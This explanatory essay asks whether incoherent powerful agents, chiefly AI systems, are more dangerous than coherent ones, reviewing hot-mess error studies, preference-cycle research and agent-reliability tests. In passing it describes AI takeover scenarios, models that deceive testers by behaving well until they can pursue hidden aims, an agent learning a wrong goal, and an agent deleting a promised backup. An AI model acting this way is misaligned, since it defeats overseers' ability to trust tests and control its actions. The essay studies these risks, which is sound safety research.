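# Are incoherent agents more dangerous than coherent ones? Prediction, bargaining, deterrence and accident when a powerful agent is inconsistent

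## What does it mean for a powerful agent to be incoherent?

A powerful agent is a person, organisation, state or artificial intelligence (AI) system whose choices can cause very large or irreversible harm. Such an agent is coherent if its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes that stays the same across contexts and over time, and incoherent if no such ranking fits them. Philosophers and economists have mostly treated incoherence as a problem for the agent, since an inconsistent chooser tends to get less of what it wants. It may also be a problem for everyone else, because an agent that commands an arsenal or runs a power grid may be harder to predict, bargain with and deter if it has no settled aims than if it has settled aims, even bad ones. Its inconsistency may instead keep it from doing anything as thorough as a determined opponent could.

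In AI research, the question arose as a doubt about a familiar story. Engineers build a system much more capable than any human, but it acquires a different goal from the one they intended and pursues that goal skillfully. In the standard example, a factory owner tells a system to make paperclips, and it ends up taking over governments because controlling them lets it make more paperclips. Takeover intent, the aim of gaining lasting control over people or institutions, is a means to the system's goal in this story.

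The takeover story depends on the system keeping one goal in every setting and throughout the takeover. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested instead that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal may describe their behaviour less and less well. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, applied the theory to risk. An inconsistent system's failures would look like industrial accidents, whereas a system with one wrong goal might seize power to achieve it.

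The pseudonymous writer DragonGod made a similar case from biology in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*. No human or other animal behaves as if it were maximising one fixed score over states of the world, so researchers should hesitate to expect a learned AI system to. Commenters reasonably replied that inconsistent agents can still set out to build a consistent successor, and that humans may be doing so now. Incoherence in today's systems would therefore not rule out a coherent system later.

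### Rankings and cycles

In choice theory, an agent's ranking of outcomes must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that if a ranking of finitely many outcomes has both properties, there is a utility function U that gives each outcome a number so that U(A) > U(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B.

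Choices under uncertainty call for a stricter standard, expected utility theory. As *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines it, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and prefers the prospect with the higher total. A one-in-ten chance of something worth 100, and otherwise nothing, counts for 10, so the agent prefers a sure 12. A coherent agent need not be selfish or cold, and it need not do the sums, as long as it chooses as if one list governed all its choices.

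Gustafsson opens with the simplest form of incoherence. An academic in 1955 can choose one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B because the extra prestige costs only a little money, and B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up. Each preference is reasonable alone, but together they form a loop that no utility function can represent, since U(A) would have to exceed U(B), U(B) exceed U(C), and U(C) exceed U(A).

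Suppose the dean offers her all three contracts at once. An ordinary rule for choosing well permits an option only if the chooser prefers no other available option. None of the contracts passes, because she prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. A dean who knows this can charge her $20 for each swap from A to C, C to B, and B back to A, leaving her with the contract she started with and $60 less.

Sixty dollars is a small loss, but a cycle can cause much larger losses when the steps are irreversible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) includes a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds an electric current too small for him to notice and pays him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down. He prefers every setting to the one below it, yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000,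 where he would be in agony with ten million dollars. If he follows his preference and moves up a setting each week, he ends in a state that he finds unacceptable and never wanted.

It is hard to call any of this incoherent, because any series of choices fits some ranking if the outcomes are described finely enough. Gustafsson describes a traveller who picks staying at home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. The apparent cycle disappears once we learn that the traveller minds being a coward, and that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home is then two different outcomes, depending on the alternative, and one ranking can include both. Gustafsson proposes counting two outcomes as different only where a rational agent may care about the difference. People who have to live alongside a powerful agent can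 apply a rougher test by asking whether its choices fit a ranking of things they can recognise, such as who holds a territory or whether the electricity stays on.

### Five kinds of incoherence

Cyclic preferences are loops like the academic's, and they can persist even if the agent never changes its mind. Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight language model, when they asked it which of two people a runaway car should kill. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) both report that such loops become rarer as models become more capable.

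Context-dependence means pursuing different goals when the prompt, task or setting differs. A trivial human example is a diner who orders whichever dish is listed first on the menu. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they had language models choose between two tasks and then do the chosen one: several models strongly favoured an option because of its place in the list. Nobody has a reason to care about an option's place in a list, so describing the outcomes more finely does not make this choice coherent, as it did for the traveller. DragonGod thinks that values in general are influences activated by particular contexts, and if so, this kind of incoherence is normal for minds.

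An agent is temporally inconsistent when its preferences change over time, so that it later undoes what it chose earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the moment to save arrives, prefers one more small indulgence. Suppose she values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days she must wait, and she can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 15. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and the larger is worth 100/16, about 6.3, so she plans to wait. On day 6 both are worth 10. On day 10 the smaller is worth 50 and the larger about 17, so she takes the 50. A person who discounted by a constant percentage each day would never reverse in this way, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same. An AI agent would be inconsistent in the same way if it promised in the first week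 of a long task to keep a backup, then deleted it in the third week without having learned anything new.

Run-to-run variance is chance variation in what the same agent chooses in the same situation. For example, a doctor may read the same scan twice and recommend surgery only one of those times. In tests by Hägele and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample to a question about its own disconnection. Such variance is incoherent only if the agent ranks one option above another, so tossing a coin to choose between two equally good routes is not incoherent.

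Hägele and colleagues also measure something narrower, which they call error-incoherence. It is the share of a model's error, defined as bias squared plus variance, that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias. Its squared error is also 9, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. The measure needs a correct answer to compare against, and it cannot detect a cycle that a model repeats on every run.

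Internal division is conflict among the parts or copies of one agent. Take a cabinet of three ministers, each with perfectly consistent views on a crisis:

| Minister | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Strike | Blockade | Talks |
| Finance | Blockade | Talks | Strike |
| Foreign affairs | Talks | Strike | Blockade |

Suppose a cabinet of three ministers prefers a strike to a blockade, a blockade to talks, and talks to a strike, each by two votes to one. If the ministers vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, any of the three policies can win, depending on which pair they vote on first. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies it to the people who rate AI answers during training. Three raters with different rankings can produce a group preference that no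 reward model, the scoring system that developers train on such ratings, can capture.

Chawla and colleagues suspect that something similar happens inside a single language model. If one noisy ranking produced its choices, a model that picked A over B and B over C at least half the time would pick A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models they tested broke this rule by more than chance could explain, even when the wording and the order of options were held fixed. A statistical model that first draws one of several consistent rankings and then chooses by it often predicted the answers better than a single noisy ranking did. The researchers make no claim about mechanism from this behavioural evidence. They also list other possible sources of cycles, including comparing options on several dimensions at once, which is how the academic's loop arises in one undivided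 mind.

The five kinds of incoherence overlap, but they look different to other people. Someone who knew how the saver discounts the future could name the day she will change her mind, so her inconsistency is quite predictable even though her promises are unreliable. With run-to-run variance, no amount of knowledge about the agent settles what it will do next, although the frequencies of its actions may be steady enough to plan around. An agent with cyclic preferences may look orderly for years if it never meets all its options together. A divided agent can be consistent within any one episode if a single faction or ranking is in charge throughout. An argument that incoherence makes an agent unpredictable, or ruins bargains, will therefore hold for only some kinds.

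### Strange goals and poor skills

People sometimes call an opponent mad even though the opponent is consistent. In "The Political Uses of Madness", a lecture given in Boston in March 1959, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished unpredictability from abnormal payoffs, as McManus (2019) describes in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who threatens a war that would ruin both sides, and asked what could make the threat believable. The blackmailer might be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks the blackmailer "is at least 1% likely to do anything". Or the blackmailer might have abnormal payoffs, and be "perfectly predictable, consistent, rational" but act on values the victim did not expect, such as complete indifference to the costs of war. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a companion lecture from the same month, treats estimates of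 payoffs as subjective, which leaves no grounds for calling unusual ones irrational.

A blackmailer with abnormal payoffs and the paperclip system are both coherent, however odd their goals. Unpredictability is closer to incoherence, but it depends on what the observer knows, while incoherence is a property of the agent's choices. A poker player who bluffs at random to win more money is unpredictable and coherent, and so is a sane leader who feigns volatility to frighten an enemy, as the "madman theory" of bargaining recommends. McManus revises Ellsberg's distinction by separating leaders who have extreme preferences but pursue them rationally from leaders who do not decide by weighing consequences. She also asks whether each leader's madness extends to every issue or only to some. Even her second group is mixed, because a leader who keeps a vow regardless of the consequences belongs to it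 but may behave more consistently than the other leaders involved.

Lack of ability can also be mistaken for incoherence. A chess beginner's moves may look erratic to a master, but the beginner is trying to win throughout. Similarly, a language model that is trying to answer a hard question correctly, and cannot, may guess differently each time. Its error-incoherence will be high even though its goal hasn't changed. High error-incoherence on difficult problems is therefore weak evidence that a system has inconsistent goals. The reverse combination is just as possible, and more worrying. An agent can be excellent at every task it takes up and have no stable view of which tasks are worth doing.

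### Two agents of equal power

Consistency usually makes an agent more effective, so most casual comparisons of coherent and incoherent agents confuse consistency with power. A company that changes its strategy every month wastes much of its money, and a rival that sticks to one plan will seem more formidable, but mainly because it is more effective. To isolate the effect of incoherence, we have to compare two equally powerful agents that differ only in consistency. Equally powerful agents have the same resources and knowledge, and can carry out any single act equally well. Suppose two AI systems run identical electricity grids with identical permissions. One ranks outcomes in a single stable order, which may be the order its designers intended or a terrible one. The other's choices fit no such order, and it may protect the hospitals' supply on Monday and cut it on Tuesday to save fuel.

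The coherent and incoherent agents being compared must be equally able to carry out each individual act. Some harms take years of work towards one end, and over that much time consistency is part of an agent's power. If equal power meant an equal chance of completing every long plan, the comparison would assume away the incoherent agent's most obvious weakness. Comparing the agents act by act leaves open whether incoherence spoils long plans and how far that protects anyone.

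Incoherence increases the danger if, of two such agents, the inconsistent one is likely to do more very large or irreversible harm, and reduces it if that agent is likely to do less. If the expected harm is about the same, incoherence leaves the danger unchanged, and how much power an agent has and the safeguards around it matter more than the consistency of its aims.

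## How incoherent are capable AI systems?

The hot mess theory predicts that AI systems become less coherent as they become more capable. If they instead become more coherent, powerful but incoherent systems would be rare, and most of the danger would come from coherent ones. Since 2023 researchers have tested the theory by splitting models' errors into consistent and inconsistent parts, looking for contradictions in models' choices, and giving models the same task many times. These methods detect different kinds of incoherence, which partly explains why their results differ.

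### The 2023 survey

The theory began with a survey of 14 of Sohl-Dickstein's acquaintances, who had doctorates or were working towards them and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people listed 60 entities in total, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The six were asked to judge how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the lists and didn't tell the raters his hypothesis.

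In what Sohl-Dickstein called a pilot survey, one group of people ranked entities by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. Raters also judged machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also offered a rival explanation for the results, which is that people understand less of what a crow is doing than of what a sea anemone is doing, and may mistake sensible actions they don't understand for confusion.

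He also pointed out that a less coherent entity may still be the more effective one. Roughly, an entity's effective capability is its raw capability multiplied by the fraction of it that works towards the same end. An agent with a raw capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50, while a less coherent agent with a raw capability of 300 that applies a third of it coherently has 100. He added that the familiar scenario of a system skilfully pursuing one wrong goal would become more worrying if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

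### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all models from the summer of 2025 or earlier. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, where automated unit tests check each repair, and answered questions about AI safety, including some about their own survival.

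Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples for each set. The variance on those two tests therefore includes some context-dependence as well as chance.

For each question, the researchers split the error into bias squared, which reflects how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which reflects how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In the multiple-choice tests, the models gave a probability for each option, and the main results use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Other distance measures gave similar results.

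On SWE-bench, a model whose repairs pass a particular unit test in half of its runs has an average score of 0.5, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.5 short of a pass, so the squared bias is 0.25. Every run is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is also 0.25. The error is the sum of the two, 0.5, and the error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, also 0.5. If the model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so the error-incoherence is p. It is therefore 0 for a test that the model always fails and 0.99 for one that it fails once in a hundred runs. To score a whole set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error.

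### What the hot mess study found

Their firmest result is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held for the science questions, the software repairs and the safety questions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so to rule out difficulty as the explanation, the researchers compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were much more error-incoherent, although their average accuracy was similar.

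The SWE-bench formula suggests that the link between length and error-incoherence isn't trivial, although a commenter on the forum LessWrong called it that because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. For each unit test, error-incoherence equals the model's pass rate, so it would fall if longer tasks merely lowered the chance of passing each test. Instead, total error and error-incoherence both rose with the number of actions. On long tasks, a larger share of the error must therefore have come from unit tests that the model passes in some runs and fails in others.

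The effect of model size was mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest they used, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest group. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

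The researchers also built an artificial test with an exactly known goal. They wrote an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a stretched, bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, and recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long. They trained small language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the optimiser's next step. They then tested each model from 4,096 starting points, letting it take 2,048 steps from each by following its own predictions. Larger models finished closer to the bottom of the bowl, but bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

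This variance comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated runs. The models always output the most likely next digit, so a model that started twice from the same point would take the same path. The variance shows that larger models still follow long paths imprecisely, but it gives no sign of a changing goal.

The study also found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget, which lets it think for longer on every question, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the increase that occurred when a model happened to reason for longer than usual. Averaging several answers to the same question also helped, making variance inversely proportional to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts.

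Hägele and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a reason why errors become less consistent. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise for a fixed goal. Critics answered that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably creates models that do. A member of the research team agreed, and said the point was that developers have to work for every useful property and nothing guarantees that a model will learn to pursue a goal consistently before it learns the right goal. The argument is therefore a reason not to assume coherence, but it gives little idea of how much coherence training will produce.

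### A share is not an amount

Error-incoherence describes the composition of a model's error and leaves out its size. Compare two imaginary models:

| | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.9 |

Model B's errors are far more incoherent by this measure, although its total error is 25 times smaller. Its variance is less than a fifth of Model A's, so it behaves less erratically. Its error-incoherence is high only because its bias has almost disappeared. Something similar happened in the Qwen3 tests, where bias and variance both fell as models grew, but variance fell more slowly on the hardest questions. The study's finding that larger models are "more incoherent" therefore does not mean that they behave more erratically.

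*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a long critique on LessWrong, opens with the same point. It describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and argues that the model's high error-incoherence is no reassurance that it will not pursue harmful goals. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as highly coherent. A member of the research team replied that the hypothetical model would be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time. That follows if the model's errors reflect its goals, which the critics dispute.

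### Do scattered errors reveal scattered goals?

A model may be biased because it cannot do better or because it is aiming at something else, and the decomposition gives both the same score. In the bowl experiment, which the critique uses as its example, the smallest models miss the bottom because they are weak, not because they are aiming elsewhere. Larger models that show less bias may only be more skilled. The research team replied that regularities in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that such measurements are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. Scaling laws have a good record of predicting the same quantity at a larger scale, but that record does not cover the disputed inference from the scatter of wrong answers to the consistency of a system's aims.

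*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* also objects that the study excludes, by assumption, deliberate deceivers, which behave well under testing so that they can pursue other aims later. In the comments below it, a member of the study's team replied that a deceiver would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true once the deceiver acts on its aims, but during the test it gives the answers the testers want, so its hidden aim adds nothing to the measured bias. Its remaining errors are ordinary slips, which may be mostly variance. An honest but clumsy system and a capable deceiver could therefore get the same score.

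Another commenter gave a better defence of the study, arguing that a system with strong general skills and the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it can identify which action serves that goal. In one well-known experiment, an agent learned to run reliably to the right in a video game instead of fetching a coin. If capable models fail in scattered ways instead, that is some evidence that they don't combine great skill with a wrong goal, though the commenter thought this evidence extremely weak. Another reader objected that randomness is sometimes the best strategy, so even a skilled agent with one fixed goal may vary its actions.

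A separate post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts that the scatter is real but doubts that it has a single cause. An agent may read an important warning early in a task and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may miss a danger because it does not ask a question or run a check that would have revealed it. Or it may have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Only the last failure involves the agent's values. To tell the three apart, the post proposes repeating the warning just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information, then seeing which failures disappear. Without test results, the post predicts that forgotten context will account for most of the failures, since forgetting should get worse as tasks get longer. If so, the hot mess study mostly measured poor memory. An agent running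 an electricity grid would be dangerous if it forgot that hospitals come first, but a reminder might fix that problem, while it would not resolve a conflict between the agent's priorities.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that the measure also misses errors that are too consistent to notice. The measure compares answers with benchmark labels, so a model can keep passing while its answers drift steadily away from reality. Kinne founded a company that offers a method for detecting such drift, so has an interest in the problem. The argument holds when the labels are out of date, but if they are correct, the decomposition would catch steady drift as bias.

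Hägele and colleagues concede much of this. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single run are consistent with one another are separate matters. The revised paper narrows "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", though the abstract on the conference page still uses the original word. The team also rewrote its blog post, which now describes the results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents.

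The paper discusses two further limits. First, bias is defined only relative to a known target, so the method cannot measure open-ended or hidden goals. Second, bias can arise because the model departs from its training objective or because that objective departs from what the developers wanted. The researchers believe that their tasks contained little of the latter kind, but they worry that where an objective is badly specified, it could account for nearly all the remaining error as models become more capable. Such a system would consistently pursue the wrong goal, and the hot mess study gives no reason to think this unlikely.

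### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Researchers can look for incoherent goals more directly by asking models what they prefer and checking whether the answers fit together. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a loop, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce loops in a quarter of the sets. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

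That looks much like the warning sign Sohl-Dickstein described, with capability and coherence rising together. But the method removes some incoherence before coherence is measured. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that favours the first option appears indifferent rather than inconsistent. The combined ranking also may not describe any single conversation. As Chawla and colleagues point out, users see a model's answers one at a time, and successive answers may come from different underlying rankings.

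The same study found a kind of incoherence that grows with scale. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, the kind of discounting that makes the saver in the previous section abandon her plans. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers did not test whether a model would reverse a plan as the date approached. If its choices did follow the curve over time, it would be temporally inconsistent, even if its preferences on any one day contained few loops.

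In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim of rising coherence more strictly. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. For example, a ladder might run from protecting a small wood to protecting an entire rainforest, with a new concert hall as the rival option. As the protected area grows, a coherent model should choose it over the concert hall at least as often as before. They compared the versions on 100 ladders with 30 rival statements, asking about each pair 20 times, and counted how often the rate at which the model chose the ladder's outcome never fell from one version to the next.

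Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these sequences had no dip, with a range from 10.1% for a model without fine-tuning to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time, so they could distinguish better versions from worse ones. The dips therefore amount to cycles. For example, a model prefers rung five to rung four and leans towards rung four over the rival statement, but leans towards the rival statement over rung five.

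The test is strict, because a sequence fails if any of its six steps goes down, even by one answer out of 20. If the steps were independent, a model would need to get about 92% of them right to pass 60% of the sequences. But a model that ignored the ladder and made the same choice at every rung would also pass. Opus 4.6's average curve was nearly flat, so part of its high score may come from indifference to the changes. Mazeika and colleagues may have found so few loops partly because outcomes picked at random from a varied list are often far apart in value. Neighbouring rungs are close together, and small contradictions are easier to find among close options.

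Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3% of the sequences, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Three related models are too few to settle whether size matters, particularly since developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

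Pass rates varied with the subject of the choice. Models with reasoning turned on passed 89% of the sequences about life and species, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the texts they learned from. Random noise would not explain the gap, because it would have affected all subjects about equally.

Other studies find that the form of a question changes the answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models favoured in short answers to everyday dilemmas with those they favoured in longer arguments. It found only weak correlations, though the models it tested were small and are now old. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a model's answers to differently constructed questions fitted a single set of dollar values, and found large inconsistencies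 that varied with the question and the model. It also notes that people are inconsistent, so a designer who wants to replace human judgements with a model's needs to know which are more inconsistent.

Some changes of setting matter more than others. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues' method produces hold up under translation into seven languages, rewording and the addition of unrelated text, whereas models' answers to opinion and personality questionnaires often shift with such changes. The paper is mainly about how a larger change, in the context where people deploy a model, reshapes the model's preferences and values.

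### Steadier gamblers

In the most recent study, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (November 2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. They used repeated choices to work out the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that a model treats as equal in value to the gamble. They then repeated the test, sometimes with the same wording and sometimes with changes that should not matter, such as a different order of options.

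Across fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the answers generally became steadier with each generation, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones. With the wording fixed, the certainty equivalent of GPT-5.6 Sol varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.030 tokens, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash with one of 0.002. Claude Opus 5 was less steady. Its standard deviation was 0.312, and its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure payments together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but these figures measure spread, so a larger one means less stability.)

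Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that the steadier models have acquired a settled attitude to risk. They think newer models calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. More broadly, models seem to be consistent where one rule clearly applies and inconsistent where they have to decide which rule to use. Tests with realistic stories support this. When a low result triggered a stated disaster, such as a bank seizure or a bridge closure, models chose cautiously, and rewording hardly changed their choices. When a low result meant only less revenue or fewer trips, small changes in the prompt moved the certainty equivalent several times as far as in the disaster stories. Ajayi and colleagues' results on personal freedom also fit this pattern.

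A model can answer one gamble consistently and still take a different attitude to risk in another. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty when it was worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% in the smaller gamble and 24% in the larger one. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, valued the 20-token gamble at 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and at 7.76 when it chose for a human. These differences are not incoherent in the strict sense, because an agent with a single ranking of options can be more cautious with large sums or with other people's money.

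### Twenty attempts at the same task

By late 2026 the models in the hot mess study were more than a year old, and newer systems were working as agents on long tasks. Tests of these agents now often repeat the same task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three measures: how often a single attempt succeeds, whether at least one of several attempts succeeds, and whether all of them do. An agent can usually succeed at least once in several attempts but rarely succeed in all of them.

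*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was large:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

GPT-5.2 succeeded in every attempt on 44 tasks and in none on 77. On the other 386, about three quarters of the total, it succeeded only some of the time. The best models were much more reliable. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated rate of success in all 20 attempts, at 47.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts. If its chance of success were the same on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about two tasks in 100,000. Its actual rate is much higher because it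 completes many tasks almost every time, and most of its failures are on the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol was in both sets of tests. Its valuations of a simple gamble hardly varied. It completed most of the business tasks at least once, but only about a fifth of them every time. Either result alone would give a poor idea of how consistent the model is. The business results also don't show whether an attempt failed because the agent made a mistake or because it pursued something other than the task.

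Reliability is hard to measure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied on 18% of them for a GPT model and on 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. Of the 24 tasks with at least one pass, only 12 passed every time, and a single run could not have shown which 12. The variation was concentrated in a minority of tasks, and the typical task hardly varied. The Sonnet model had also been tested in the same configuration on a set of 87 tasks that included these 50, and in that round its results varied on only 25% of the tasks.

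## Is an incoherent agent harder to predict and oversee?

### Predicting the result without the moves

A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov cannot predict his next move, but can predict with some confidence that Kasparov will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how this is possible. Whether guessing the next move of Kasparov or of an ordinary grandmaster, Yudkowsky would pick the move that looked best to Yudkowsky himself. His beliefs about the two players differ only in the result he expects. He expects Kasparov to win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and thinks Kasparov is good enough to achieve it.

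Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure where the trip will end, and he would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and took a different route. He only needs to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the city. He can make this forecast before he gets into the car, while he can still refuse the lift. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent control of a power grid needs this kind of forecast, because control may be hard to take back.

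Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows that an agent's aim can change the outcome you should expect even when it doesn't change your predictions of individual moves. Suppose you assign a probability to each move that Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, might make next. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for the two programs are identical at every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely from Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed, so your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one, so you can expect to win sooner.

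RandomBlue is weak as well as aimless, so it does not show what happens when power is equal. A third program could play at Deep Blue's full strength but toss a coin before each game to decide whether to try to win or to lose. All its moves would be skilful, but an ordinary opponent who knew how strong it was could only give even odds on the result. If it tossed the coin again every ten moves, even someone who had seen the first toss could not forecast the result. Yudkowsky's friend would be just as hard to forecast if at each junction he might prefer the airport, the beach or his own bed. However well he drove, his passenger would have to predict every turn to know where they were going.

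The argument from goals works only if the observer knows the goal. A coherent agent may keep its goal secret, but Arbital suggests that an observer can look for a short description of what the agent's past actions brought about, guess that this was the aim, and expect the agent to keep pursuing it. Some forecasts are possible even without knowing the goal, because many goals call for the same means. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. The same reasoning underlies the prediction, in the takeover story, that a system with almost any ambitious goal will find control useful. These methods work less well on an incoherent agent, because there may be no goal that briefly describes what its past actions brought about.

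People can also foresee a result without being able to prevent it, as when a chess player expects to lose to Kasparov and does. If a coherent agent has a bad aim, its predictability helps people mainly while they can still decide how much power to give it.

### How much can clean tests prove?

An erratic agent's individual choices may be unpredictable while the frequency of each kind of choice stays steady. Similarly, an insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down this year, but it can set premiums that cover the fires. If a grid operator knew that a controller would wrongly cut off a hospital once in 10,000 decisions, the operator could install backup generators or decide that the controller wasn't worth the risk.

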